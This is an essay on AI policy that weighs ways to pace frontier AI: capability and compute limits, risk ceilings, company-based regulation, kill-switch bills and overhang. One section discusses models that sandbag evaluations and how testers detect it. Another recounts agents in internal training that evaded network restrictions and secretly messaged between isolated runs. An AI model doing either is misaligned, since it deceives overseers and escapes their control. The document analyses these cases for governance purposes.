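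A regulator needs less information to enforce a limit on the level of capability than a limit on its rate of growth, since it only has to know whether a new model is better than an old one. Lawmakers could therefore replace a speed limit with a timetable of permitted levels, for instance by banning any model better than Fable 5 until 2028. They would not have to measure equal steps in capability, but they would have to choose the later levels before anyone knew what models at those levels could do.

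### Models that do worse on purpose

Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary work. A company could also train a model to do badly on certain tasks, or give the testers a poor harness. Either way, the score would understate what the model can do, and the company would benefit from that under a cap.

Private tests would help, because a company can't easily prepare a model to fail questions it has never seen. The AI Futures Project also suggests briefly training the model on AI research tasks before testing it. If the model is hiding a skill, a little training should bring it out quickly. The training may also teach the model something new, so the result could be slightly too high. AI auditors could also read the company's research for signs that someone had trained the model to underperform.

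Companies already do some of this checking. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's awareness of testing and any deliberate underperformance. These methods make it less likely that an ability stays hidden, but they can't rule it out, and they work only if the regulator can train and examine the model itself.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

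IFP pointed out that Anthropic's steeper trend conflicts with Epoch AI's steady one. In October, Google DeepMind also reported steady growth, using its own index. All three trends could be right because they track different things.

Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company. On its index, Fable 5 was only half a point above the existing trend in June, or about two weeks of progress. By mid-August the trend predicted 164.5 points, and no newer model had beaten Fable 5's 162.48. If anything, the public frontier was slightly behind the trend, though well within the margin of error.

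Anthropic measures its models, including unreleased ones, with its own version of Epoch AI's index. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and published their conclusions on 5 November. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

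METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests a third, that the Mythos jump was a fluke or mostly a gain in coding by AI agents. That doubt was reasonable when Mythos was a single data point, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump fits only the public models. Including Anthropic's newer internal models makes the trend itself look steeper.

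Epoch AI's table also contains some evidence for Anthropic's side. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic started that second period about three points behind GPT-5, so part of the faster rise was catching up, which doesn't move the frontier. Anthropic also released nothing better over the summer, so extending the calculation to 1 September reduces the speed-up from 1.7 times to 1.3. These figures are rough because each score could be off by several points.

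The cause is disputed too, which matters for a rule like Davidson's that depends on whether AI is responsible. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. METR guessed in November that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the more recent acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

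### A regulator with one index

A law could have required a regulator to cut a company's research compute if AI progress exceeded a certain multiple of its earlier rate. Whether the regulator had to make the cut would then have depended on which index the law used to measure progress.

| Measurement | Speed-up | If the law's limit were 1.5 times | If it were 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: best public models | None found | No action | No action |
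| Google DeepMind: its own models | None found | No action | No action |
| METR: models from all developers | 1.4 | No action | No action |
| METR: Anthropic's models, some unreleased | 1.9 | Cut Anthropic's research compute | No action |

A regulator using Epoch AI's index would not have acted while the company that most worried METR sped up. With Anthropic's index, the regulator would have had to act if the limit were 1.5 but not if it were 2, though the confidence interval includes both numbers.

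Companies would fight hard over small differences near the limit. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, which also called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July. This is an argument about wording while the policy is voluntary, but if the limit were law, it could decide whether a company loses much of its research compute.

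Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI's first analysis of the change used data up to at least November 2025 and dated it to April 2024, while its later work ties it to the first reasoning models, in September 2024. So it took more than a year to establish the speed-up, and the date is still uncertain. If a company's rate of progress doubled again, it might be several model generations ahead by the time a regulator could prove it.

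A rule that limited progress to half the usual rate wouldn't depend on this dispute, because even steady progress would exceed the limit. But it would still depend on individual scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76. Under the seven-point law, the model would have become legal in August 2026 at the low score and in July 2027 at the high score. If the government had to prove a violation, the earlier date would apply, and companies would have little reason to help make the tests more precise. If companies had to prove compliance, they would have to wait until July 2027.

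A regulator would probably do better to use these scores to adjust a limit on compute, as the AI Futures Project recommends for its compute floors. An error of a few points would then change a company's research budget slightly instead of making a model illegal. In 2026, for instance, the mixed results could have justified a modest cut to Anthropic's budget while METR examined the unreleased models. The regulator would need a legal right to test those models. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first risk report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but only because the companies agreed.

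## Could the rule bind risk, or the company, instead of speed?

Neither compute nor test scores measure how carefully a company behaves. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One checks everything its models do, while the other lets them rewrite its training code unsupervised. A cap on compute or scores would treat them alike, although the second company is more dangerous. A risk ceiling, which caps the assessed probability of catastrophe, would treat them differently.

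### One per cent a month

As an example, the AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of 1% existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) per company per month. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each would estimate in advance how much risk a company's plans create over a coming period, because nobody could learn from an AI takeover afterwards. The regulator would then compare a weighted average of the estimates with the ceiling.

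The group's best guess is that this is the ideal rule, mainly because it rewards developers for reducing risk. Suppose Heron's makers could switch to a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. Switching would waste nine-tenths of their allowance under a compute cap, but under a risk ceiling it would lower their assessed risk and might let them build the next model sooner. If they caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the ceiling would also reward them for withdrawing it, whereas a speed limit would only make them continue more slowly.

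In principle, a ceiling is also very hard to get around by swapping inputs. If extra inference or a better harness makes a system more dangerous, the assessors should raise their estimate, regardless of how the model was trained.

The 1% comes from a worked example. The group supposes that full-speed progress from automated coding to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. It guesses that a risk ceiling could cut this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months.

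The group admits this is an enormous risk to allow. US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of one per cent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash.

A monthly ceiling doesn't limit total risk either. If the same three companies each stayed at 1% a month for 30 months, their combined risk would be about 60%. A law would therefore need to limit total risk as well, or set the monthly ceiling low enough to keep the total acceptable for however long the dangerous period lasts.

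### Who decides what the risk is?

Nobody can measure this kind of risk, so the assessors would have to rely on judgement, and whoever chose them would largely decide what the company may do. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 1% and 5%. With equal weights the average is 2.1%, which is over the legal limit. If the government replaces the third assessor with someone who says 0.5%, the average falls to 0.6%, well under the limit.

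Disagreements this large are normal. The AI Futures Project's estimate is 75%, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. These figures cover different periods and outcomes, but those differences can't explain most of the gap.

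The AI Futures Project fears political abuse because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Officials could also take bribes under a compute rule, but that would be easier to catch because whether a company used the chips for research is a matter of fact. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and few institutions could resist that pressure for long. A weak ceiling might do harm by replacing simpler rules that are harder to game.

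Even honest assessors would miss some dangers. A ceiling on this month's risk gives companies little reason to fund safety research that will take several years to produce results, and it may not count what happens after somebody steals a model. METR's reports on AI companies are among the closest existing examples of these assessments, but they don't give numerical estimates of risk. The group therefore ranks the risk ceiling last among its options, after a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, and limits on the models that companies may use in research.

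### Why slowing down can add risk

Gan asks what a regulator could promise with a risk ceiling, and divides the danger into two kinds. State hazard comes from having a model in operation, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from creating a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much more capable the new model is, not on how long the work took.

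Imagine that Heron's makers take two years instead of one to build its successor. Heron runs for twice as long, so it has twice as many chances to do something terrible, while the jump to the successor is exactly as risky as before. If nothing else changes, the delay has made a catastrophe more likely. It helps only if safety researchers use the extra time to make Heron and its successor safer. Gan writes this as:

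monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the danger halves each time S rises by about 0.7. A pause sets the pace to zero, which removes the step hazard but leaves the state hazard of every model still running.

The effect of any rule therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Compute floors, which reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, fix how fast capability can grow. If safety research goes badly, capability still arrives on the same dates, but the danger is greater. A risk ceiling fixes the danger instead, so a company has to wait until it knows enough to continue. Gan set both rules to cause a maximum delay of 12 months at baseline research productivity, then lowered it.

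| Productivity of safety research | Delay under compute floors | Delay under a risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half of baseline | 12 months | 25 months |
| A quarter of baseline | 12 months | 52 months |

If safety research achieved nothing, the floors would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on the models used for research, set to cause the same delay at baseline, would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the time it adds comes late, when the models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project counts that late time as an advantage. Whether it is one could depend on how much safety research benefits from better models.

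These increases also depend on Gan's assumption that half of the danger is state hazard. If nearly all of it came from creating new models, a useless delay would do almost no harm. But anyone who proposes a speed limit for safety reasons is counting on people to use the time well.

### Promising safety and a date together

A government may want to promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline, so that a rival country doesn't catch up. Gan shows that the government can't guarantee both unless it knows that safety research is at least somewhat productive.

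In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed one. At this rate, a catastrophe would be almost certain within a couple of months. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Safety knowledge must therefore cut the hazard 57-fold, which takes 5.8 halvings. If a company used all its compute for safety research at baseline productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the full reduction would take about 17.2 months.

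The deadline leaves 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and the 12 that a rival would supposedly need to catch up. At baseline productivity, the research takes 17.2 months, which fits. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. The research fits only if productivity is at least 57% of the baseline (17.2 divided by 30).

That calculation is generous, since it leaves no compute for building models. Gan also describes a plan that would work, in which companies use all their compute for safety research for the first year, then follow their original development schedule a year late. By then their compute has quadrupled, so the schedule needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Companies keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the baseline. At exactly that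 level, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the baseline scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

The plan would feel harsher than the 13% loss suggests, because customers would get nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because most of the value comes later, when companies have far more chips. Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months regardless of the rule. Companies without customers for two and a half years could hardly pay for that, so a government would probably have to pay for it or accept a slower plan.

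In a version that gives up less, companies spend 7.5 months on safety research and then keep serving customers while they develop new models. This reduces five-year services by 4.1% and value over two years by about half. The risk is again 8%, but the plan works only if safety research is at least as productive as the baseline.

The baseline is a guess. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a risk ceiling could reduce the danger from 75% to 40%, treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause, and calculated that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. The 18 months, the 75% and the one-year deadline come from the same worked example. Gan calls them judgements, not estimates, so the 8% is not a forecast.

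The main scenario also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models protects equally well against much stronger ones, and this assumption may matter even more. If half of that knowledge lost its value as models grew stronger, the first plan would need safety research to be more productive than the baseline. Safety researchers disagree about how well their methods will work on stronger models, and the answer may depend on models that don't exist yet.

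The argument about the two promises doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A regulator that wants to limit both danger and delay has to find out how quickly safety research reduces danger, and at the moment it couldn't tell whether the rate is 8% a month or 1%. Gan also notes that companies staying exactly at the scenario's monthly ceiling for all 30 months would run a total risk of 77%, slightly more than with no rule. His plans carry much less risk because they stay far below the ceiling most of the time.

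### Regulating the company

If risk is too hard to measure, a law could at least apply to the organisation that creates it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Its sample text would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

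They argue first that a model's training compute is a poor measure of whether a system is dangerous. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released its first reasoning models. One of them, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with less compute than the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A system of hundreds of small models working together might also be dangerous, even if each model falls below the threshold.

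It is also getting harder to define which models a law should cover. Suppose a model is large enough for a law to cover it, and it invents a design that lets its developer train an equally dangerous model with a hundredth of the compute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the smaller model counts because a large one designed it, and whether it still counts if human researchers did half the work. A law that covers the company would cover both models, so lawmakers wouldn't have to settle these questions.

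Some risks come from how a company operates, not from any particular model. A spy could steal a training method from a company with poor security, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. It makes sense for drug regulators to approve one product at a time because a pill doesn't change in that way after it leaves the factory.

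They also warn against applying a law only to models with dangerous properties. A developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for those properties, and the public depends heavily on developers to look.

A company might try to split its research among several firms that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating firms under common control as one. Perhaps five to ten American companies are near the frontier, so a split would also be easy to notice.

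A more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to small companies. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, a much smaller firm may be able to afford in a year or two what only the largest companies can afford today. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

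A bigger limitation for pacing is that the $1 billion threshold only determines which companies the rule covers. Their duties could range from publishing a few documents to undergoing the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. The company does well on most of the tests for a rule's object, since it is easy to see, easy to write into law and slow to change. But a company isn't a quantity, so a legislature that wants to slow one down still has to choose something to limit.

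### Revenue tests and spending tests

Lawmakers have started to combine tests for companies with tests for models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step.

| Law or bill | Test for the company | Test for the model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
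| California SB 27 | More than $1 billion spent on frontier research and development in 12 months | More than 10^25 operations | Bill |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million in annual revenue from the model | Training compute worth more than $100 million | Bill |

Another federal bill, *The Frontier Act* in the U.S. House, defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses to train a model.

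A spending test suits a pacing rule better than a revenue test does. Companies spend money on research before they have anything to sell, so a spending test can cover a model still in development. A company that kept its best model secret and used it only to build the next one would earn nothing from it directly. The Kill Switch Act's test might not cover that model, even though the model could be speeding up progress more than any other.

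### The power to stop

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to use it. Lieu's office complains that the government had to stretch an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

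The department could respond to a "loss-of-control scenario" with anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes such a scenario as a model taking a risky action that its developer didn't intend. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also have the department update the definitions of who and what the act covers within 90 days of enactment and then every year, so that they could change with the technology.

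A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. That is about a seventh of what OpenAI would spend on compute per day this year if it meets its commitment of about $50 billion. The penalty would be a serious expense, but a company that believed it was months away from a decisive lead might pay it.

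The bill has not become law. Lieu, now chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that President Trump promised before the election to veto Democratic bills if Republicans lost their majority.

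In September, the Senate blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Republican, to speed up a separate kill switch bill, as Mark (2026) reported in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*. That month, other senators were negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

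Even if Congress passed the Kill Switch Act, it would do little to pace development. The bill, as its sponsors describe it, would let the government shut down a running model but not pause training. In Gan's terms, a shutdown removes the model's state hazard, but the step hazard continues if the company goes on training the next one. A pause in training would stop the step hazard but leave the state hazard of models already running, so a government that wanted to stop both would need both powers.

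### What OpenAI stopped, and how fast

OpenAI has shown that a frontier company can stop training. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. On 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

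So a regulator wouldn't have to invent a way to pause a company's most advanced training. A company can do this without closing its whole business, and can start again within two weeks. But the two pauses together lasted less than a month, and people could keep planning experiments and writing code during them. The pauses probably delayed OpenAI's next models by a few weeks at most.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the events behind the Hugging Face breach. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and sent messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. A switch that works in 35 seconds is of limited use if people take two months to realise they should press it.

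Stopping the tests didn't remove the cause, either. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had been using, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A halt gives people time to find a fix, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself.

OpenAI also made these decisions itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish what they find, but can't stop anything. They would start by having each company name the people who can halt its work and say whether anyone has ever tested that power. Contracts and laws could later give an outsider the same power. They also recommend learning from stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. An AI law could require a halt after certain events, such as a model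 reaching the internet without permission. Such an event would be much easier to judge than a 1% risk, though the law would only catch the dangers that lawmakers had thought of.

### The case against any stable object

Some critics think governments won't find anything they can limit for long. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI but gives three reasons for doubting that they can restrain its development.

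One obstacle to an international agreement on AI is that inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for. A uranium enrichment plant is large and easy to recognise, while a data centre that trains AI looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Anyone can copy a finished model in seconds, and the basic methods are public. Another obstacle is that countries tend to abandon agreements that harm their interests too much, and AI offers military as well as economic power. Finally, AI has far more useful applications than nuclear weapons do. Restrictions would affect doctors, farmers and programmers, and Koonin thinks no government could resist their opposition indefinitely.

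He applies this to companies too. Supervisors have power over banks because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found its supervisors intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across countries or release its models for anyone to use.

Koonin would still require American companies to document their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body. He sees merit in supervisors who can demand fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. He would also strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks, fund research into how models work and seek narrow international agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons. He would make American leadership a goal in itself, because he thinks a rule that slows only Western companies would let countries with less accountability take the lead.

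Koonin's point about detection is much stronger for small projects than for the frontier. He mentions a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented chips, which would be hard to spot. But the Texas site where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra is well known. The chips there also give a government some of the leverage that a charter gives a bank supervisor, because data centres take a company much longer to move abroad than staff. These objections weaken as better methods let smaller clusters do the same work, so Koonin may be right about the next ten years even if he is wrong about the next two.

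On self-interest, the AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would slow them too. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again. The group also thinks China might choose to regulate for its own reasons. That is possible, but a rule that ends when a rival gets close to the lead can guarantee only a temporary delay.

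Koonin wrote in June, before the Hugging Face breach and the calls for pacing from the companies' leaders. The politics have probably become more favourable to restraint since then. In a poll that Lieu's office cites, 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. But supporting an emergency switch is much easier than giving up better medicine for several years, and AI safety advocates commissioned some of the polling. Some pacing rules would also spare current users, since compute floors would push companies to serve more customers. The losses would fall on people waiting for something that only a later model could do, who may not know they are losing anything.

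### Aiming at a moving target

Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that nobody yet knows enough to write a comprehensive law, but he doesn't claim that regulation is impossible. He published the essay in July 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, a result he welcomed.

His main example is the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers first wrote rules for particular uses of AI, and then general-purpose models arrived. They added a threshold for training compute, and then companies began to get better results from inference. Each time, the law targeted the technology of the moment. Tracking where the chips go wouldn't have given much warning, because the same chips can do pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference. Effects on jobs or growth could appear too late if a new method improved AI overnight.

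Leicht considers two ways around this. Rules that work for any technology, such as reporting duties and whistleblower protection, are worth having but too small for the problem. Conditional rules, which take effect only when AI passes some test, need a condition, and it will either be so vague that it causes endless uncertainty or so specific that companies can game it. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect yet. These problems are a serious objection to the Institute for Progress's proposal to act only after a company crosses a danger threshold, and to a risk ceiling, which depends on the kind of expert panel that Leicht calls too vague.

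While policy researchers look for better designs, he would pass transparency rules, build expertise in government and make society more resilient. Sixteen months later, he still complained that nobody knew what pacing meant, so he evidently didn't think researchers had found a better design.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offered a partial answer in the same month as Leicht's essay. Companies change more slowly than models do, so a law can name the companies and require them to report what they are building, even if nobody knows what the next method will be. They think the main purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers learn what the risks are. This fits well with what Leicht would do anyway, but it does not slow AI development.

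His argument is a bigger problem for a pacing rule the longer the rule has to last. The EU spent years writing a law that it meant to keep for many more. A rule that only has to delay AI by a year could use a rough measure such as research compute, even if that measure would be useless in five years. But that might be the year AI takes over much of the research and changes the methods faster than ever. Congress could respond with a law that defines which companies are covered and lets a regulator choose what to limit and by how much. The regulator could then adjust the limits as the technology changes, but it would also have much of the discretion that the AI Futures Project fears a hostile government would abuse.

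## How long can a limit last before stored-up progress or rivals defeat it?

While a law limits one input to AI, the others keep improving. Suppose it caps training runs at their present size for two years. Companies go on buying faster chips, so Heron's makers could soon train a much larger model than the law allows. Their researchers also find better methods, so matching Heron takes less compute than before. An overhang is progress that becomes possible during a restriction but goes unused until the restriction ends.

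The amount of stored-up progress depends on the rule. Suppose training compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold. Under the freeze, Heron's makers can use better methods as they are developed, in runs of legal size, so only the extra chips go unused. After two years they could train with 20 times as much compute, equivalent to about 14 months of ordinary progress. If the law had instead stopped all frontier training but allowed small experiments, unused methods would build up too. The first run after the pause could then use about 180 times as much effective compute, making two years of progress in a run that might last a few months. The real jump would probably be smaller, because methods tested only in small experiments often work less well in large runs.

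An overhang also makes the limit harder to enforce while it lasts. If a capability takes a $500 million training run today and methods improve threefold a year, reaching that capability will cost about $6 million in four years, even if chips never get cheaper. At tenfold a year, it will cost $50,000. As Calero points out, more companies and countries can then reach the forbidden level, and each has more to gain by breaking the rule. A government could respond by letting capability rise faster or by restricting chip factories and research, which Calero expects to be very costly. It could also keep raising the cap slowly until progress reaches a natural limit, but nobody knows when that would happen.

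### Getting the extra time when it matters

Calero's main argument against a short pause is that it may not add time in the critical window, the range of capability in which preparation is most useful and AI is not yet truly dangerous. Safety researchers might get the most done there, because they could experiment on models close to the ones they fear and use those models as assistants. If companies pause for six months well before the window and then carry on as usual, they enter it six months later but spend no longer inside it. If they are still using up an overhang when they get there, they go through it faster than they would have without the pause.

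Gan's scenario, which runs from automated coding to AI that beats top experts, can illustrate this with numbers. If a company starts with 100 units of compute, puts 50 into capabilities research and doubles its compute every six months, it has 400 units after a year. The original 50 is then an eighth of the total. Six months later it has 800 units, and an eighth of that is 100, which is what it would have used six months into its original schedule. A company that starts this research a year late can therefore follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and reach every milestone a year late.

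That leaves the company with 350 units for other work when it starts, compared with 50 on the original schedule. It could use them for safety research, as in Gan's plans for keeping risk low. If it instead put half of its compute into capabilities again, it would start with 200 units of research compute rather than 50, and its research would go twice as fast if speed is proportional to the square root of compute. The table applies Gan's formula to these choices and to a pause at the scenario's halfway point in capability.

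| What the company does | Reaches halfway | Reaches the end | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 15.1 | Month 18 | 2.9 months |
| Pauses for the first year, then uses an eighth of its compute | Month 27.1 | Month 30 | 2.9 months |
| Pauses for the first year, then uses half of its compute | Month 21.1 | Month 23.2 | 2.1 months |
| Pauses for a year at halfway, then uses half of its compute | Month 15.1 | Month 28.6 | 13.5 months |

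An early one-year pause delays the end by only about five months, and shortens the last stretch, if the company then returns to full speed. A one-year pause at the halfway point gives researchers more than a year with highly capable models. So an early pause needs a limit on research afterwards, or companies will recover more than half of the delay.

A late pause is much harder to time. At full speed, the second half of the scenario lasts less than three months, so a regulator who took three months to recognise the halfway point would miss the whole second half. Calero would therefore start slowing companies down before the window and keep adjusting the limit as they pass through it. Staying in the window longer is also dangerous, because spies have more time to steal the models and more people learn to misuse them. Calero would still prefer a pause if the danger was likely to appear suddenly,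 or if preparation took so long that no slowdown could provide enough time.

Starting early has other advantages that the table leaves out. The AI Futures Project wants companies to try moderate pacing now, partly because officials would learn how to do it and the precedent would make later limits easier. If everyone waits for AI that can do all of a software engineer's work, the government might change its mind, or people might still be arguing about whether that AI exists when more dangerous systems arrive. I think time before the critical window still has some value, though probably less than time inside it.

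Long limits may also produce a smaller overhang than short ones. Six months is too short to change what chip makers are building. But Calero notes that five years of slower AI progress would reduce demand for chips, and chip makers improve largely by producing and selling more of them. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, companies would have 32 times as much after five years instead of about 1,000 times. The size of this effect depends on the rule. A rule that makes companies serve more customers protects the revenue that pays for new chips, so it costs less but lets the overhang grow. Chips are also scarce now, and customers might use whatever chips companies moved out of research. Calero thinks this scarcity would limit the overhang too, but a company could move those chips back to research once the rule ended.

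### How far ahead is the United States?

A national rule doesn't bind companies abroad, so it can last only as long as the country can tolerate their catching up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms.

The shorter figure is consistent with public data. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a forum thread, a commenter calculates a similar gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 23 October. The model scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, about the level GPT-5.5 Pro had reached six months earlier. These comparisons leave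 out unreleased models, so the gap between the companies' best internal systems could be larger or smaller.

We can't tell from the current gap between American and Chinese models how fast China would advance if the US slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the US, including through smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation from American models. A US slowdown would not affect the homegrown part, but it would give Chinese companies less to copy.

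*America First*, an essay written soon after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, likewise suggests that an American rule might slow both countries without a treaty. It calls this speculation and asks for a measure of how much each foreign model draws on American ones.

### The dispute over distillation

US officials think Chinese AI companies owe much of their progress to American models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies say the companies hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. At the end of the month,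 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and people were already arguing about Kimi K3 by 23 July. Six weeks is long enough for some post-training, but it is hard to see how Fable 5 could explain most of what Kimi K3 can do. Researchers quoted on 23 July in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation, and some highlighted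 the model's technical innovations.

Anthropic has given the most specific numbers. It attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, including more than 28.8 million to Alibaba in about six weeks, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the American think tank SCSP. Nobody has independently verified these counts. If they are right, the exchanges would provide a lot of training material, since DeepSeek substantially improved a smaller model with only 800,000 examples. SCSP also recognises real Chinese engineering gains and cautions that benchmark scores can't separate those from the effects of distillation.

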